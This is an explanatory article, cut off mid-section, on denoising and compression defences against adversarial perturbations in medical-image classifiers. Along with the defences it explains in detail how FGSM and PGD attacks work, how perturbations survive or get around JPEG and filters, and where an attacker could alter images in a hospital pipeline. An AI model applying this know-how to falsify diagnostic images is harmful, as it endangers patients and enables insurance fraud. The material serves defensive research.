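# Denoising and compression as defences against adversarial perturbations in medical images

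## Imperceptible perturbations and the task of a pre-processing defence

Deep-learning models can grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, flag abnormal chest X-rays, outline skin lesions and identify tumour subtypes on microscope slides. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to such an image, computed to make the model err while the image looks unchanged to a person. Random noise of the same size usually does far less damage because it isn't tailored to the model's weaknesses. A pre-processing defence leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and instead transforms every image before it reaches the model, for instance by smoothing or compressing it. The aim is to remove any perturbation while preserving the signs of disease.

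### The attack and its budget

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, set out the notation that follows. The diagnostic model is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a diagnosis, and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, an array of small numbers with the same shape as the image. The attack succeeds when

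$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change each pixel. An ordinary digital image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel by at most two levels. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and most attacks change nearly all of them. Radiographs often have more grey levels. In a 12-bit image, which has 4,096, a budget of 1/255 of the range covers about sixteen levels.

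To find a damaging $\delta$, the attacker uses the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. Training a network lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

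The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction and moves every pixel by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient again after each one:

$$\hat{x}^{\,t+1} = \Pi\Big(\hat{x}^{\,t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(f(\hat{x}^{\,t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

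If the change to a pixel exceeds the budget, the operator $\Pi$ reduces it to the limit. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM because the best direction changes as the image changes, and FGSM computes it only once.

Such small changes may work because networks behave roughly linearly, an explanation the survey credits to Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose the model's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight $w_i$ on value $i$. An attacker who changed each value by $\epsilon$, matching the sign of its weight, would shift the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. These shifts add up across the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, whereas random changes mostly cancel. The survey also reports an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that models rely on patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people do not use. If they are right, a filter that removes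 such patterns also removes some of the evidence behind the model's correct answers.

Dong and colleagues measured the damage on several datasets, including Messidor, a set of 1,200 photographs of the back of the eye (fundus images) graded for diabetic retinopathy. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on 960 of the images, which leaves 240 for testing. Their PGD attack took 20 steps. The table gives the undefended model's percentage accuracy, first for sorting the images into two classes and then for assigning one of four grades.

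| Budget | Two classes, FGSM | Two classes, PGD | Four grades, FGSM | Four grades, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.3 | 71.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1/255 | 47.1 | 21.3 | 22.1 | 12.5 |
| 2/255 | 38.8 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 4/255 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.0 |

The two-class model classifies 171 of 240 images correctly without an attack, 51 when PGD may change each pixel by up to one grey level, 21 at two levels and none at eight. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the attack steers the model to wrong answers rather than only confusing it. In the FGSM column for four grades, accuracy rises from 9.2% to 20.4% when the budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255. A single large step can overshoot the damaging region, so a defence tested only against FGSM may look better than it is.

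An unattacked accuracy of 71.3% is modest for a two-class task, but the chest X-ray results below suggest that a much more accurate model can fail in the same way. Models that outline structures are also vulnerable. On chest X-rays, the survey's lung-outlining network had a Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect) of 0.988 without an attack. One version of PGD lowered it to 0.840 at 1/255 and to 0.350 at 8/255.

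### What specialists can see

Many papers call their perturbations imperceptible without asking a clinician. In *Robust convolutional neural networks against adversarial attacks on medical images*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2022) asked radiologists to judge whether the two images in pairs of chest X-rays were the same or different, and asked retinal specialists to do the same with fundus photographs. For each image type, the two images were identical in 50 pairs, and one of them had a PGD perturbation in the other 50.

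With a budget of 1, viewers spotted 4% of the altered X-rays and 19% of the altered fundus photographs. With a budget of 2, they spotted 92% of each type. They almost never called identical images different, so careless guessing does not explain the low figures at a budget of 1. The unit is evidently one grey level out of 255, since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. PGD at a budget of 1 reduced the model's accuracy on X-rays from 93.76% to zero.

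The visibility threshold in this test therefore lies between one and two grey levels, below the 8/255 that is the standard budget in many robustness papers. However, the specialists had the original beside the altered copy and knew that some pairs differed. A radiologist at work sees only one image and is looking for disease, so would probably miss somewhat larger perturbations.

Evidence for microscopy is more limited and gives a much higher threshold. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked three small tiles from kidney-tumour slides at 50 strengths each and asked one doctor whether noise was visible. The doctor began to see it at a budget of 0.19 for attacks on a ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The scale appears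 to run from 0 to 1, which would put these thresholds at roughly 48 and 33 grey levels. Stained tissue has a busy texture that may hide noise, but one observer and three tiles are too few to establish a threshold, and the task differed from the paired comparison that Shi and colleagues used.

More important for defence, the models failed under perturbations far too small to see. At a perturbation budget of 0.0015, the ResNet's area under the ROC curve for kidney-tumour subtypes (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.960 to 0.429, and the vision transformer's fell from 0.958 to 0.827.

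Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, describe a perturbation with a budget of 20 as imperceptible and support this by printing altered tissue images beside the originals. On a chest X-ray, specialists noticed a perturbation with a tenth of that budget. Visibility depends on the image as well as the budget, so a perturbation that is invisible in one type of image may be visible in another.

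### Who could alter an image, and where

Dong and colleagues consider money the strongest motive for an attack, because health-insurance fraud is already common and an altered image could mislead an automated system that decides on reimbursement. They also mention terrorism and unfair competition. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises Finlayson and colleagues' argument about why medicine is exposed. Guidelines often require an insurer to cover a procedure if the patient meets set criteria, so a party that wants the procedure covered has a reason to alter a borderline image to meet them. Experts disagree on borderline images, which makes a wrong answer hard to recognise. Medical imaging is also highly standardised, so a perturbation does not have to work under changing light or camera angles.

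These attacks target a finished model, and *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* calls them evasion attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training images, so a filter in front of the finished model is applied too late to protect training.

An image usually passes from the scanner or camera over the hospital network to an archive, and software later fetches it, resizes it and feeds it to the model. Someone with access to the scanner's workstation, the network, the archive or that software could in principle add a perturbation. A clinic that submits images to an insurer already holds the files, so it doesn't need to break in. Where the perturbation is added affects how much of it reaches the model, and a filter only helps if it runs after that point. Resizing can alter a perturbation added in the archive, but one added after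 resizing, just before the image enters the model, is unchanged. A perturbation budget of 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1 is less than half a grey level, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would round it away. An attacker using a perturbation that small would have to change the pixel values in the computer's memory.

The evidence above comes from experiments on research datasets and from hypothetical cases, and none of it documents an attack on a real patient's images in a working hospital. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review, described adversarial attacks as "somewhat theoretical at present". An attack could still have happened without being noticed, since a successful one would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

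### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on attacked images, means little without the attack and the budget. For a pre-processing defence it also matters what the attacker knew about the defence. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the diagnostic model alone, in ignorance of the filter in front of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker includes the filter, written here as $\psi$, in the calculation and solves

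$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(\psi(x+\delta)), y\big).$$

An attacker who has no access to the target model can use a transfer attack. They compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on the two models sharing weaknesses.

Papers often call an attacker who knows everything about the target model white-box, and one who can only submit images and read the outputs black-box. These labels can mislead when a filter is present, because an attacker may know every weight in the diagnostic model without knowing about the filter. A paper can therefore correctly describe a test as white-box even if the attack was not adapted to the filter.

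Keeping the model secret gives some protection against transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, and used them against the two-class ResNet-18 from the table. Accuracy fell to 47.5% at 1/255 and 10.4% at 8/255, compared with 21.3% and zero when they attacked ResNet-18 directly. Secrecy helps much less if the attacker can query the model. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the model's output probabilities. It cut accuracy to 13.3% at 1/255, lower than the 21.3% PGD reached with full access to the gradients.

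Wang and colleagues tested all three situations on pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from huge collections of slides and pass them to small classifiers. They computed one fixed noise pattern on the model UNI2-h and added it to images for other models, including Virchow2, whose accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52%. A low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail, largely restored accuracy when the pattern had been computed without the filter. When they included the filter in the attack calculation, accuracy fell again in every model they tested, so whether the filter appears to work depends on which experiment a paper reports.

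### The defender's objective

Dong and colleagues write the task of a pre-processing module $\psi$ as a sum of two losses to minimise, averaged over the images in a dataset:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big( L\big(f(\psi(x+\delta)), y\big) + \lambda \, L\big(f(\psi(x)), y\big) \Big).$$

The left-hand term is small when the model correctly diagnoses an attacked image after filtering. The right-hand term is small when the model correctly diagnoses an unattacked image after the same filtering, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. The module must handle both kinds of image because it receives no information about which ones are perturbed. Returning every image unchanged would not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it would stop no attacks. If the module instead replaced every image with a uniform grey square, it would remove all perturbations along with the information needed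 for diagnosis.

The module $\psi$ can be a neural network that learns from examples, or a fixed operation such as a blur, whose only adjustable setting is its strength. In both cases the formula scores the module by the model's answers, so an image that looks clean to a radiologist can score worse than one that looks slightly soft.

The pre-processing formula does not specify how the attacker chose $\delta$. A developer can therefore minimise it with perturbations computed against $f$ alone, and the result will be a defence against oblivious attackers. The survey's formula for adversarial training instead maximises over $\delta$, so the defender has to cope with the worst perturbation for the current model.

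Dong and colleagues consider pre-processing defences convenient and safe because nobody has to retrain or modify the diagnostic model. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor will often have neither the weights nor the training images, but it can still filter images before they reach the model. It would have to test the filter and model together, because the filtered images differ from those on which the vendor tested the model. Despite the convenience, the survey classifies only a small fraction of medical defence studies as pre-processing.

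The alternatives to pre-processing change the diagnostic model or add a separate classifier. Adversarial training trains the diagnostic model on attacked images, which lowered accuracy on clean ones in the survey's benchmark. Detection uses a separate classifier to reject attacked images without diagnosing them. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that it detects large perturbations more accurately than small ones. Denoising can also be applied to the model's internal features. Shi and colleagues do this with extra layers throughout the network, which requires building and training a new model. They prefer it to denoising the input, which they describe as generally ineffective.

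Dong and colleagues also warn that pre-processing is more likely to destroy the regions that decide a diagnosis than it would be in everyday photographs, because those regions may occupy only a few pixels. Early diabetic retinopathy, for example, shows up as microaneurysms, tiny red dots on the retina. If software shrinks a photograph from 2,240 pixels wide to the 224 that many networks accept, a dot ten pixels across becomes a single pixel. A filter that removes isolated, faint variations between pixels may then remove the dot too.

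## Smoothing filters and image compression

The simplest pre-processing defences are blurs, noise filters and compression formats such as JPEG, which were all developed for other purposes. They have no trained parts, so a hospital can run them with ordinary imaging software. All of them keep large variations in an image and discard small ones. "Small" can refer to the distance between pixels, the difference in brightness or the strength of a repeating pattern, so methods that define it differently remove different perturbations and signs of disease.

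### Gaussian and median filters

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour $i$ columns and $j$ rows away gets a weight proportional to

$$w(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Averaging cancels rapid alternation between light and dark. With $\sigma = 1$, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep about 1% of their contrast, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep 29%, and stripes that repeat every sixteen keep 93%. The filter therefore works only if the perturbation consists mostly of fine detail, and some perturbations do not.

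Gaussian filtering is linear, so filtering an attacked image gives the filtered clean image plus the filtered perturbation. The amount of perturbation that remains does not depend on the image, and equally fine signs of disease shrink by the same factor. On unattacked wrist radiographs, *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* found that blurring reduced a fracture detector's accuracy more than JPEG compression did.

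A median filter sorts the pixel values in a small window and keeps the middle one, which in a 3 by 3 window is the fifth of nine values. If one pixel has the value 130 and its eight neighbours are all 100, the median is 100, whereas a plain average would be about 103. Edges stay sharp because the middle value comes from whichever side of the edge fills more of the window.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle of the nine values in its 3×3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated specks well, but FGSM changes every pixel by the full perturbation budget. In a flat region with the value 100, a budget of 2 leaves each pixel at 98 or 102, so the middle of any nine values is also 98 or 102. The filter rearranges the speckle into larger patches without making it fainter. Real tissue is rarely this flat, so the effect is usually weaker. However, the filter would remove a microaneurysm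 that covers a single pixel.

Developers often combine the two filters. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* describes a defence that applies a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ and then a 3 by 3 median filter before a network outlines the nodule. A randomised alternative in the same paper makes five copies of the scan, rescales each by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, blurs each by a random amount and averages the network's outputs. The attacker cannot predict the exact filter, but the network must run five times per scan.

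### Total-variation minimisation

Total-variation minimisation looks for the simplest image that still resembles the input. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, introduced a randomised version as a defence. Their software first discards half of the pixels at random. It then reconstructs the whole image by solving

$$\min_{z}\; \| M \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

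Here $x$ is the input and $z$ the reconstruction. The mask $M$ is 1 at the pixels the software kept and 0 elsewhere, so the left-hand term measures how far $z$ departs from $x$ at those pixels. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns, and $\lambda$, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls the weight given to smoothness.

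Total variation penalises flicker more than edges. Along a single row of pixels, an edge where the brightness rises from 100 to 140 adds 40 to the total. A flicker of plus or minus 2 over 40 pixels adds 156, because each of the 39 steps between neighbours is 4. Minimising total variation therefore tends to keep the edge and flatten the flicker, which makes images look slightly painted. It also flattens faint natural texture, a more serious loss in a scan of lung or bone than in a photograph of a car.

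The random choice of pixels gives a different reconstruction each time. An attacker who knows the method still has to find a perturbation that works for most of the possible reconstructions.

### Reducing the number of grey levels

Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to a coarser scale. Guo and colleagues reduced images to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour channel instead of 256. Each new level covers about 32 old ones, so adding 2 to a pixel's value usually doesn't change the rounded result.

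The exception is a pixel just below a boundary, where a change of 2 pushes the value into the next group and the output jumps by 32. If pixel values are spread evenly, this happens to 2 in every 32 pixels, or about 6%, so the average change across the image is still 2 grey levels but is concentrated in a few pixels. If networks behaved exactly like weighted sums, rounding would on average leave the attack as damaging as before. Rounding can still help where many pixels are well away from a boundary, as they may be in the uniform background of an X-ray, or where the network does not respond linearly to the jumps.

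Coarse bit-depth reduction can also merge a faint nodule with the tissue around it if they differ by less than 32 levels. Even so, it remains a common baseline because it takes one line of code. *Medusa* (2025), which presents an attack on medical systems that retrieve records to help them interpret an image, includes it among four defences.

### How JPEG removes a perturbation

JPEG is designed to discard detail that people barely notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* that compression should therefore remove much of an imperceptible perturbation. To apply this defence, the software compresses and decompresses the image before passing it to the diagnostic model.

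1. The encoder converts a colour image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at reduced resolution. A greyscale image skips this step.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 pixel values in each block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one particular wave pattern.
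4. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. The decoder multiplies each whole number by the same step size and reverses the transform.

For a block with pixel values $f(x,y)$, the coefficient for component $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{4}C(u)C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

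where $C(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and every other $C$ equals 1. Component (0,0) represents the block's average brightness, and higher numbers represent faster alternation. With a step size $q$, the decoder recovers

$$\hat{F} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/q).$$

In a greyscale image, nearly all the loss comes from this rounding. The rounding steps are generally larger for fine patterns than for broad ones, so fine patterns lose the most information.

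An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2 grey levels could add a pattern aligned with component (4,4). In each direction, the cosine's signs repeat the pattern plus, minus, minus, plus, and the product of the two cosines is always plus or minus one half. If the attacker adds 2 where the product is positive and subtracts 2 where it is negative, all 64 contributions have the same sign, and the coefficient shifts by $\frac{1}{4} \times 64 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2} = 16$.

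The example luminance table in the JPEG standard gives this component a step of 68. Common software scales that to 34 at quality 75 and to 14 at quality 90. The accompanying table shows how rounding affects the shift of 16.

| Quality | Step | Clean coefficient | Clean, after JPEG | Attacked, before JPEG | Attacked, after JPEG | Shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
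| 90 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 75 | 34 | 10 | 0 | 26 | 34 | 34 |

At quality 75, if an attack raises a coefficient from 0 to 16, compression rounds it back to 0 and the pattern disappears. At quality 90, the 16 rounds to 14, so most of the pattern survives. If the clean coefficient is 10, the attack raises it to 26. At quality 75, the attacked value rounds to 34 and the clean value rounds to 0, so compression increases the shift from 16 to 34. A pattern of plus or minus 2 grey levels then becomes one of about plus or minus 4.

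If clean coefficients were spread evenly, JPEG would turn a shift of 16 into 34 in 47% of blocks and 0 in the rest, so the average shift would still be 16. In practice, JPEG removes more of the perturbation because most fine-pattern coefficients in smooth parts of an image are already close to 0. It should remove the least where the image has strong natural texture.

Compression removes less of a perturbation that varies slowly across the block. For example, a perturbation of plus or minus 2 aligned with component (1,1) shifts that coefficient by about 13. The quantisation step for this coefficient is 6 at quality 75, so a value of 0 in the clean image becomes 12 after decompression.

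Compression also removes anatomical detail along with adversarial perturbations. At quality 75, any (4,4) pattern fainter than about 2.1 grey levels rounds to 0, whether it comes from an attack or from lung tissue. Lower quality settings remove stronger perturbations, but also stronger anatomical texture. As expected, *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that accuracy on attacked images rose as quantisation became coarser, then fell when it became too coarse.

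Only lossy compression has any of these effects. Medical archives often use lossless formats, which return every pixel exactly as it was, perturbation included.

### Random and redesigned quantisation

If the compression quality is fixed, an attacker can work out which patterns will survive. *Shield* (2018) makes this harder by choosing a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each block. In the example above, the steps for component (4,4) at these qualities are 170, 85, 54 and 27. A shift of 16 from a clean value of 0 is rounded to 0 at the three lower qualities but rounded up to 27 at quality 80, so about a quarter of the blocks would keep an enlarged version of the pattern.

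Other researchers have redesigned the quantisation table, because its usual values are based on what people notice and may not match where perturbations lie. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) measures how much of the adversarial perturbation falls in each frequency component, then divides the components into two groups accordingly and quantises them differently to balance defence with accuracy on unattacked images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a related method called feature distillation, which first chooses quantisation steps that filter out as much of the perturbation as possible, then adjusts them to restore the features the network relies on.

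Researchers have also adapted JPEG-style compression for networks that segment skin lesions or the optic disc. Segmentation is demanding because the network has to place a boundary correctly as well as recognise the object. A quantisation table tuned to known attacks may work poorly against a new one, since the attacker can put the perturbation into frequency components that the table quantises in small steps.

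A badly chosen quantisation table can act as an attack. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) applies a three-dimensional cosine transform to medical scans and searches for the table that most damages the segmentation. The attacker only chooses which coefficients to round away, without adding noise, and a cap on the step sizes limits the visible change.

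### JPEG2000 and wavelets

JPEG2000 replaces the cosine transform with a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine layers. The simplest wavelet takes two neighbouring pixels and stores their average and half their difference, so 104 and 100 become 102 and 2. If the encoder then rounds the 2 to 0, the decoder returns 102 for both pixels and the small difference is lost.

JPEG2000 works on the same principle but uses longer filters that cover several pixels. It filters the image along its rows and columns to produce a half-size version and separate sets of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The encoder repeats this on the half-size version several times. It then quantises the coefficients at each level, and can save more space by dropping their least significant bits.

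JPEG rounds a coefficient to 0 if it is smaller than half a quantisation step, while the standard quantiser in lossy JPEG2000 does so below a full step. With equal steps, the largest shift that JPEG2000 would remove from a coefficient that starts at 0 is therefore twice as large. JPEG2000 also doesn't divide the image into 8 by 8 blocks, so strong compression doesn't leave a grid of artificial edges that the diagnostic model could misread.

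*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared the two formats against FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. Both formats raised accuracy on attacked images, but JPEG2000 did better, especially at high compression rates. This is consistent with JPEG2000's lack of block edges. Hospitals already use JPEG2000 to store scans, so it would be easy to adopt as a defence, but its lossless mode would leave a perturbation intact.

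### Retraining the model on compressed images

Compression distorts images, and a model that wasn't trained on these distortions may misclassify even an unattacked image. Das and colleagues addressed this by retraining the model on compressed images, which they called vaccination. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and a set of German traffic sign images.

They trained nine versions of each network, at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10. Each version did best on images near its own quality. The one trained at quality 20, for example, was the best of the nine on heavily compressed images and the worst on lightly compressed ones. For the final defence, all nine versions classified each image at all nine qualities, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label.

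On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) reduced the original network's accuracy from 82.88% to 28.97%, and the voting system raised it to 79.57%. On unattacked images, the voting system's accuracy was 83.19%, slightly higher than the original network's. On traffic signs, the system recovered less, reaching 73.37% under FGSM with a budget of 0.08, compared with 98.59% on unattacked images. The attacks were oblivious, meaning that Das and colleagues computed them against the original network without the compression step.

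Part of JPEG's benefit may not extend to radiology. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, came at quality 100, where JPEG rounds very little. The encoder still reduces the resolution of the colour channels at that setting, and Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool put much of its perturbation in those channels. X-rays and CT scans have no colour channels. Retinal photographs and stained slides do, but their colour also carries diagnostic information.

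Retraining also makes a defence harder to assess, because the attacker's perturbation may target a model that is no longer in use. Guo and colleagues separated the effect of transforming images from that of retraining in experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. After total-variation minimisation, the unchanged network classified 30 to 40% of attacked images correctly. The most they could expect was 76%, the network's accuracy on unattacked images. When they retrained the network on transformed images and tested it on the same attacked images, accuracy rose sharply for every transformation.

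Finally, they computed new attacks against the retrained networks, and the attacker still did not know about the transformation. JPEG and bit-depth reduction became weak defences. Total-variation minimisation worked better, and the networks using it classified 31% to 48% of attacked images correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 66% of unattacked images. Much of the apparent benefit of retraining with JPEG therefore seems to have come from replacing the network that the attacker had studied.

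Attackers can do even more damage if they account for JPEG when calculating the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that Shin and Song bypassed the defence entirely by replacing JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation. Some researchers have since moved to compression with trained transforms, which *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes as less damaging to image quality at high compression.

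Retraining also requires access to the model, so it gives up the main practical advantage of pre-processing.

### Rounding on COVID-19 scans

*Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation* (Tripathi and Mishra, 2020) tested a form of grey-level reduction on 1,125 chest X-rays and 797 CT images. The X-rays came from 500 healthy people, 500 patients with pneumonia and 125 with COVID-19. The two-class version of the X-ray task was to separate the healthy group from everyone else, and the CT task was to tell patients with COVID-19 from people without it.

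Their transformation defines a set of overlapping triangular functions along the grey scale from 0 to 255. Each function peaks at one grey level and falls to zero on either side. The software replaces each pixel with the number of the function with the highest value at that pixel's grey level. In their example, pixels with the values 78, 61 and 120 become 4, 3 and 6. An attack that changes the pixels to 81, 63 and 123 produces the same output.

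Tripathi and Mishra describe this as a soft assignment that copes better with uncertainty than ordinary rounding. However, choosing the highest of several evenly spaced triangles is the same as choosing the nearest peak. The numbers in their example imply peaks about 20 grey levels apart, so the method amounts to rounding to about a dozen levels. Their own comparison supports this reading, since plain intervals 32 levels wide gave almost identical results. The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18, which they trained separately for each row. The perturbation budget was 0.008 (about 2/255) for FGSM and 8/255 for BIM.

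| Images for training and testing | X-ray, no attack | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, BIM | CT, no attack | CT, FGSM | CT, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.28 | 47.12 | 9.17 | 89.19 | 43.71 | 8.12 |
| Fuzzy levels | 96.81 | 96.49 | 95.31 | 88.31 | 86.03 | 85.21 |
| Plain intervals | 96.25 | 95.86 | 95.70 | 88.03 | 85.81 | 85.02 |

On X-rays, the fuzzy transformation lowered accuracy by half a percentage point without an attack and raised it from 9% to 95% under BIM. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a large recovery, because if BIM moved every pixel by its full budget of 8, about 40% would cross into a neighbouring 20-wide level and so change by a whole level.

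A likelier explanation is that the attack targeted a different model. Tripathi and Mishra transformed the images after attacking them and do not state which network they used to compute the perturbations. If they used the network trained on original images, the retrained network was tested only against a transfer attack that ignored the rounding. In either case, the test appears to have been oblivious.

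Their PGD results look unreliable. They list a budget of 0.3, which would be about 76 grey levels on the same scale as BIM's 8/255, enough to move a pixel across three or four fuzzy levels. Yet accuracy with the transformation was 96.54%, almost the same as without an attack. The undefended model also kept 54% accuracy under PGD, compared with 9% under BIM, even though PGD had a far larger budget and four times as many steps. The PGD attack may have used a different scale or failed to work properly.

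### Filtering chest X-rays

In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested a filter without retraining the classifier. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and selected six labels that can occur together, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the six labels.

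The filter has two stages. Pixel deflection picks pixels at random and replaces each with another from a small square around it, which disrupts the perturbation's exact pattern. Non-local means denoising then replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings, even if they are some distance away. Non-local means tends to preserve repeated structures better than a Gaussian blur of similar strength.

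Without an attack, DenseNet-121, a widely used network for chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.878 on original images and 0.703 on filtered ones. With the filter, its AUC was 0.688 under PGD with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps, and between 0.681 and 0.694 under four other attacks.

With the filter, the model performed almost as well on attacked images as on clean ones, but few hospitals would accept that level of performance. Of the total fall in AUC from 0.878 to 0.688, 0.175 occurred without any attack. Retraining on filtered images might have recovered some of that loss. Rao and colleagues tabulate the undefended model's results at a budget of 0.3, where PGD reduced the AUC to 0.027, so that figure does not measure how much the filter helped at 4/255.

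Rao and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but they computed the perturbations on the network alone and applied the filter afterwards. The attacks were therefore oblivious, and the 0.688 probably overstates the filter's effectiveness.

Adversarial training did much better in the same study. The adversarially trained network had an AUC of 0.876 on unattacked images and 0.807 under PGD, even though Rao and colleagues computed this attack directly against it. Adding the filter to adversarial training gave higher scores than adversarial training alone at budgets above about 0.03 (roughly 8/255). However, they tested the combination with perturbations computed on the ordinary DenseNet-121 instead of attacking it directly. This weaker attack may account for some or all of the advantage.

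### Filtering and compressing microscope slides

On microscope slides, the low-pass filter that Wang and colleagues tested worked only against an oblivious attack, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Blurring may also remove the texture of cell nuclei, which can help to distinguish benign from malignant tissue.

JPEG compression could affect slides differently from X-rays, because many slide scanners already save their images as JPEG. Suppose the original file used quality 75 and the defence compresses it again with the same table and block positions. The clean coefficients for component (4,4) are then already close to multiples of 34, so the second compression hardly changes them. If a perturbation shifts one of these coefficients by 16, the compression rounds it back to its original value. A clean coefficient of 10, for which compression enlarged the shift, would rarely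 occur.

This advantage disappears if the software resizes the slide or cuts out a tile whose edges do not line up with the original blocks, and pathology software commonly does both. The margin is also narrow, since a pattern of plus or minus 3 grey levels would shift the coefficient by 24, which rounds to a full step of 34. Stained tissue would probably hide a pattern of that strength.

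## Trained denoisers

A trained denoiser is a neural network that learns from examples how to undo perturbations, unlike a blur or a JPEG encoder. What it removes depends on the attacks used to create the examples and on how the developer measures error.

### Learning from attacked and clean images

To build a training set, a developer attacks clean images and stores each attacked image with its original. The denoiser $D$ receives the attacked image $x+\delta$ and returns $x' = D(x+\delta)$. In the simplest design, training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the pixel loss

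$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \| x - x' \| ,$$

which adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the clean image and those of the output. The clean image serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to supply diagnoses. The developer does need at least one classifier on which to compute the attacks.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, built a training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked each photograph in seven ways, which produced 210,000 attacked images. The attacks used FGSM and versions of it with two, four or eight steps, and were computed on three networks, separately or together. They drew the maximum change per pixel at random between 1 and 16 grey levels.

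One of the two designs compared was a denoising autoencoder. Its encoder reduces the image's resolution in stages, and its decoder rebuilds the image from what is left. The low-resolution middle is meant to keep the main structures and discard the perturbation, but it also loses fine detail. On unattacked photographs, the autoencoder lowered the accuracy of Inception v3, the classifier it was meant to protect, from 76.7% to 58.3%.

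The other design is based on the U-Net, a network that researchers developed for outlining structures in biomedical images. It adds shortcuts that carry fine detail from each stage of the encoder directly to the decoder stage with the same resolution. Liao and colleagues also changed the output. Their U-Net estimates the perturbation, written here as $\hat{\delta}$, and subtracts it:

$$x' = (x+\delta) - \hat{\delta} .$$

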